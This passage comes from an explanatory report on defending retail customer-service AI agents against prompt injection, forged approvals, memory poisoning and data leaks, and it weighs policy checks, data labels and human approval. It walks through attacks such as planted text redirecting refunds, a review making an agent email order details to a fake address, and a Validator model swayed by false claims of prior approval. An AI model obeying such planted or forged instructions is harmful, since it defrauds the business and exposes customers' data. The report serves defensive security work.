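The zeros in the first row are weak evidence for either check, because the Validator rejected every unsafe task without help. The forged approvals also led it to reject 49.1% of the safe tasks. The researchers then added an Observer, a further call to the same model that removes claims of prior approval before the Validator reads the summary. This reduced the share of safe tasks rejected to 7.4%. With the Observer in place, the Validator approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, or about 3 of 72, and the policy check stopped them. These cases are the study's only evidence that the policy check can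 catch a model's genuine misjudgement, since in the other attack the Validator failed by design.

The main result is also partly circular. The policy check used the same labels that the researchers later used to grade the outcome, so it could hardly have let an unsafe task through. They repeated the tests with a handwritten list of permitted actions that had no access to the labels, and again no unsafe task got through. In the memory-poisoning test, the handwritten list blocked no safe tasks either. But the same group had written both the tasks and the list, and the two agreed on all 60 tasks. The retailer's first set of refund rules will probably fit real requests less well, because it will have to write them for situations it didn't invent. Safin and colleagues tested only one model and one pipeline, and they didn't test an attacker who could edit the policy itself.

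### What the retailer's code can check

Suppose the payment software enforces four rules. The customer must be signed in, the order must belong to that customer, the money must go back to the original payment method, and a refund above $200 needs an employee's approval. The software itself looks up the facts it needs to check these rules. The refunds agent supplies only an order number and an amount. The table shows what would happen in several attacks.

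| Attack | Result under the four rules | What else could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A customer gives a stranger's order number | Fails | – |
| Planted text tells the agent to pay to another card | Fails | – |
| A customer claims that an employee approved $500 | Fails | – |
| A customer gets $148 back for a $48 kettle | Succeeds | Compare the amount with the price paid, minus earlier refunds |
| A customer invents a manager's approval for a late refund | Succeeds | Check the delivery date and look for a recorded exception |
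| A review makes an agent email order details to a false warranty address | Succeeds | Let the email software send order details only to the account's address |
| A customer says that an intact kettle arrived cracked | Succeeds | A photograph, a returned parcel or a limit on unreviewed claims |
| Someone who knows a customer's password asks where her parcel went | Succeeds | Never show full addresses in the chat |

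The four rules stop three of the eight attacks. Stopping each of the next three requires one more check in ordinary code, but not a better model. The warranty attack succeeds because payment rules can't stop an attack that never touches the payment software.

Code can't detect a false claim of damage, but it can limit the loss, for example by paying no more than two damage claims per customer each year without evidence.

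The case in the last row may be the most harmful. Suppose a woman has left a violent partner who still knows her account password. He signs in and asks where her latest order was delivered. The login is valid, the order belongs to the account, and the orders agent is allowed to read the address. Confidentiality labels don't help, because the software treats him as the customer. Removing full addresses from the front agent's replies would barely inconvenience honest customers, who usually know their own address, but developers are unlikely to write that rule until they have thought of this case.

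The retailer should enforce each rule as close as possible to the effect it limits, as OpenAI advises. Nothing enforces a refund limit that appears only in the refunds agent's instructions, and a limit in the front agent's software doesn't apply if another agent starts calling the refunds agent. A limit in the payment software covers all of these agents and any the retailer adds later. However, checks on tool calls don't cover what agents tell customers. If the policy agent accepts a fake notice as real, the front agent may promise a customer a refund that the payment software later refuses.

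### Human approval and fatigue

A person can judge things that code can't, such as whether a photograph shows a crack from a fall. Human approval works only if the person is attentive and sees accurate information, and if the approval comes through a channel the attacker doesn't control, as the BodySnatcher attack on ServiceNow showed.

Each approval also takes time, so the number an agent needs matters. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's o3-mini. The middle column gives each agent's total approvals across all the tasks it completed.

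| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels and policy checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia, the researchers' own agent, has access to the labels and policies, so it can plan around them. It can also ask a person to endorse a piece of untrusted text once instead of approving every action that follows from it, so an email that lists ten tasks needs only one decision. But if the person carelessly endorses a malicious email, that email is trusted for everything that follows, which would make this a bad way to handle customers' messages.

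The evidence on approval fatigue is mostly indirect. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who saw frequent security prompts began to approve them without careful thought. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers will approve unsafe actions, and that even vigilant reviewers may miss data hidden in invisible characters. None of these researchers measured how often people supervising agents approve attacks. Kolluri and colleagues found that labels can greatly reduce the number of prompts, but they assumed that the reviewer approves every legitimate action and stops every malicious one, so their results don't measure how many more attacks people would catch with fewer prompts.

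The effect could be large. If the retailer gets 500 refund requests a day, an employee who spends one minute on each works for more than eight hours and may see only one or two frauds. Reviewing only the 25 requests above $200 would let her spend 20 minutes on each in the same time.

OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar tool. For a late refund of $260, the screen should show the delivery date and state that the customer claims a manager approved the refund, but that there is no record of the approval.

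Labels can't replace people altogether. Kolluri and colleagues point out that policy checks guard against attacks but not against all of a model's own errors. An agent that misreads an honest request and refunds the wrong item from the customer's order may pass every check.

### Official guidance and current products

The main public guidance supports the same limits. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, puts prompt injection first in its list for applications built on language models. The list also includes excessive agency, which Safin and colleagues describe as an agent having more capability or permission than it needs. OWASP's 2026 Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, and insecure communication between agents.

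NIST, the US standards agency, has long recommended "zero trust" security, in which a system verifies each request even if it comes from inside the company's own network. Under this approach, the retailer's payment software shouldn't trust a request merely because the refunds agent sent it. NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. OpenAI's guide cites NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative and a summary of responses that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation received about agent security, but neither is a finished standard that the retailer could check its pipeline against.

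Data-flow controls have begun to appear in mainstream products, but mostly as experimental options. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents, though Microsoft's documentation classes FIDES as experimental. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes similar controls in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent. Users have to switch them on, and they enforce policies only for selected tools from GitHub's MCP server.

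That server can also label what it returns. It marks content from public code repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. If a stranger uses a post in a public repository to tell an agent to copy private code into a public comment, a policy can block the comment because the agent has read both untrusted and private text. But the labels are coarse, so text that an intruder writes in a private repository through a stolen account would count as trusted.

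A retailer that built a customer-service pipeline with Agent Framework would have to supply much of the protection itself. To add an MCP server to Microsoft's experimental labelling gateway, a developer has to specify the format of each tool's results, write a function that labels them, and write or choose a policy. For the retailer's email tool, that policy would need to state who may receive an order record.
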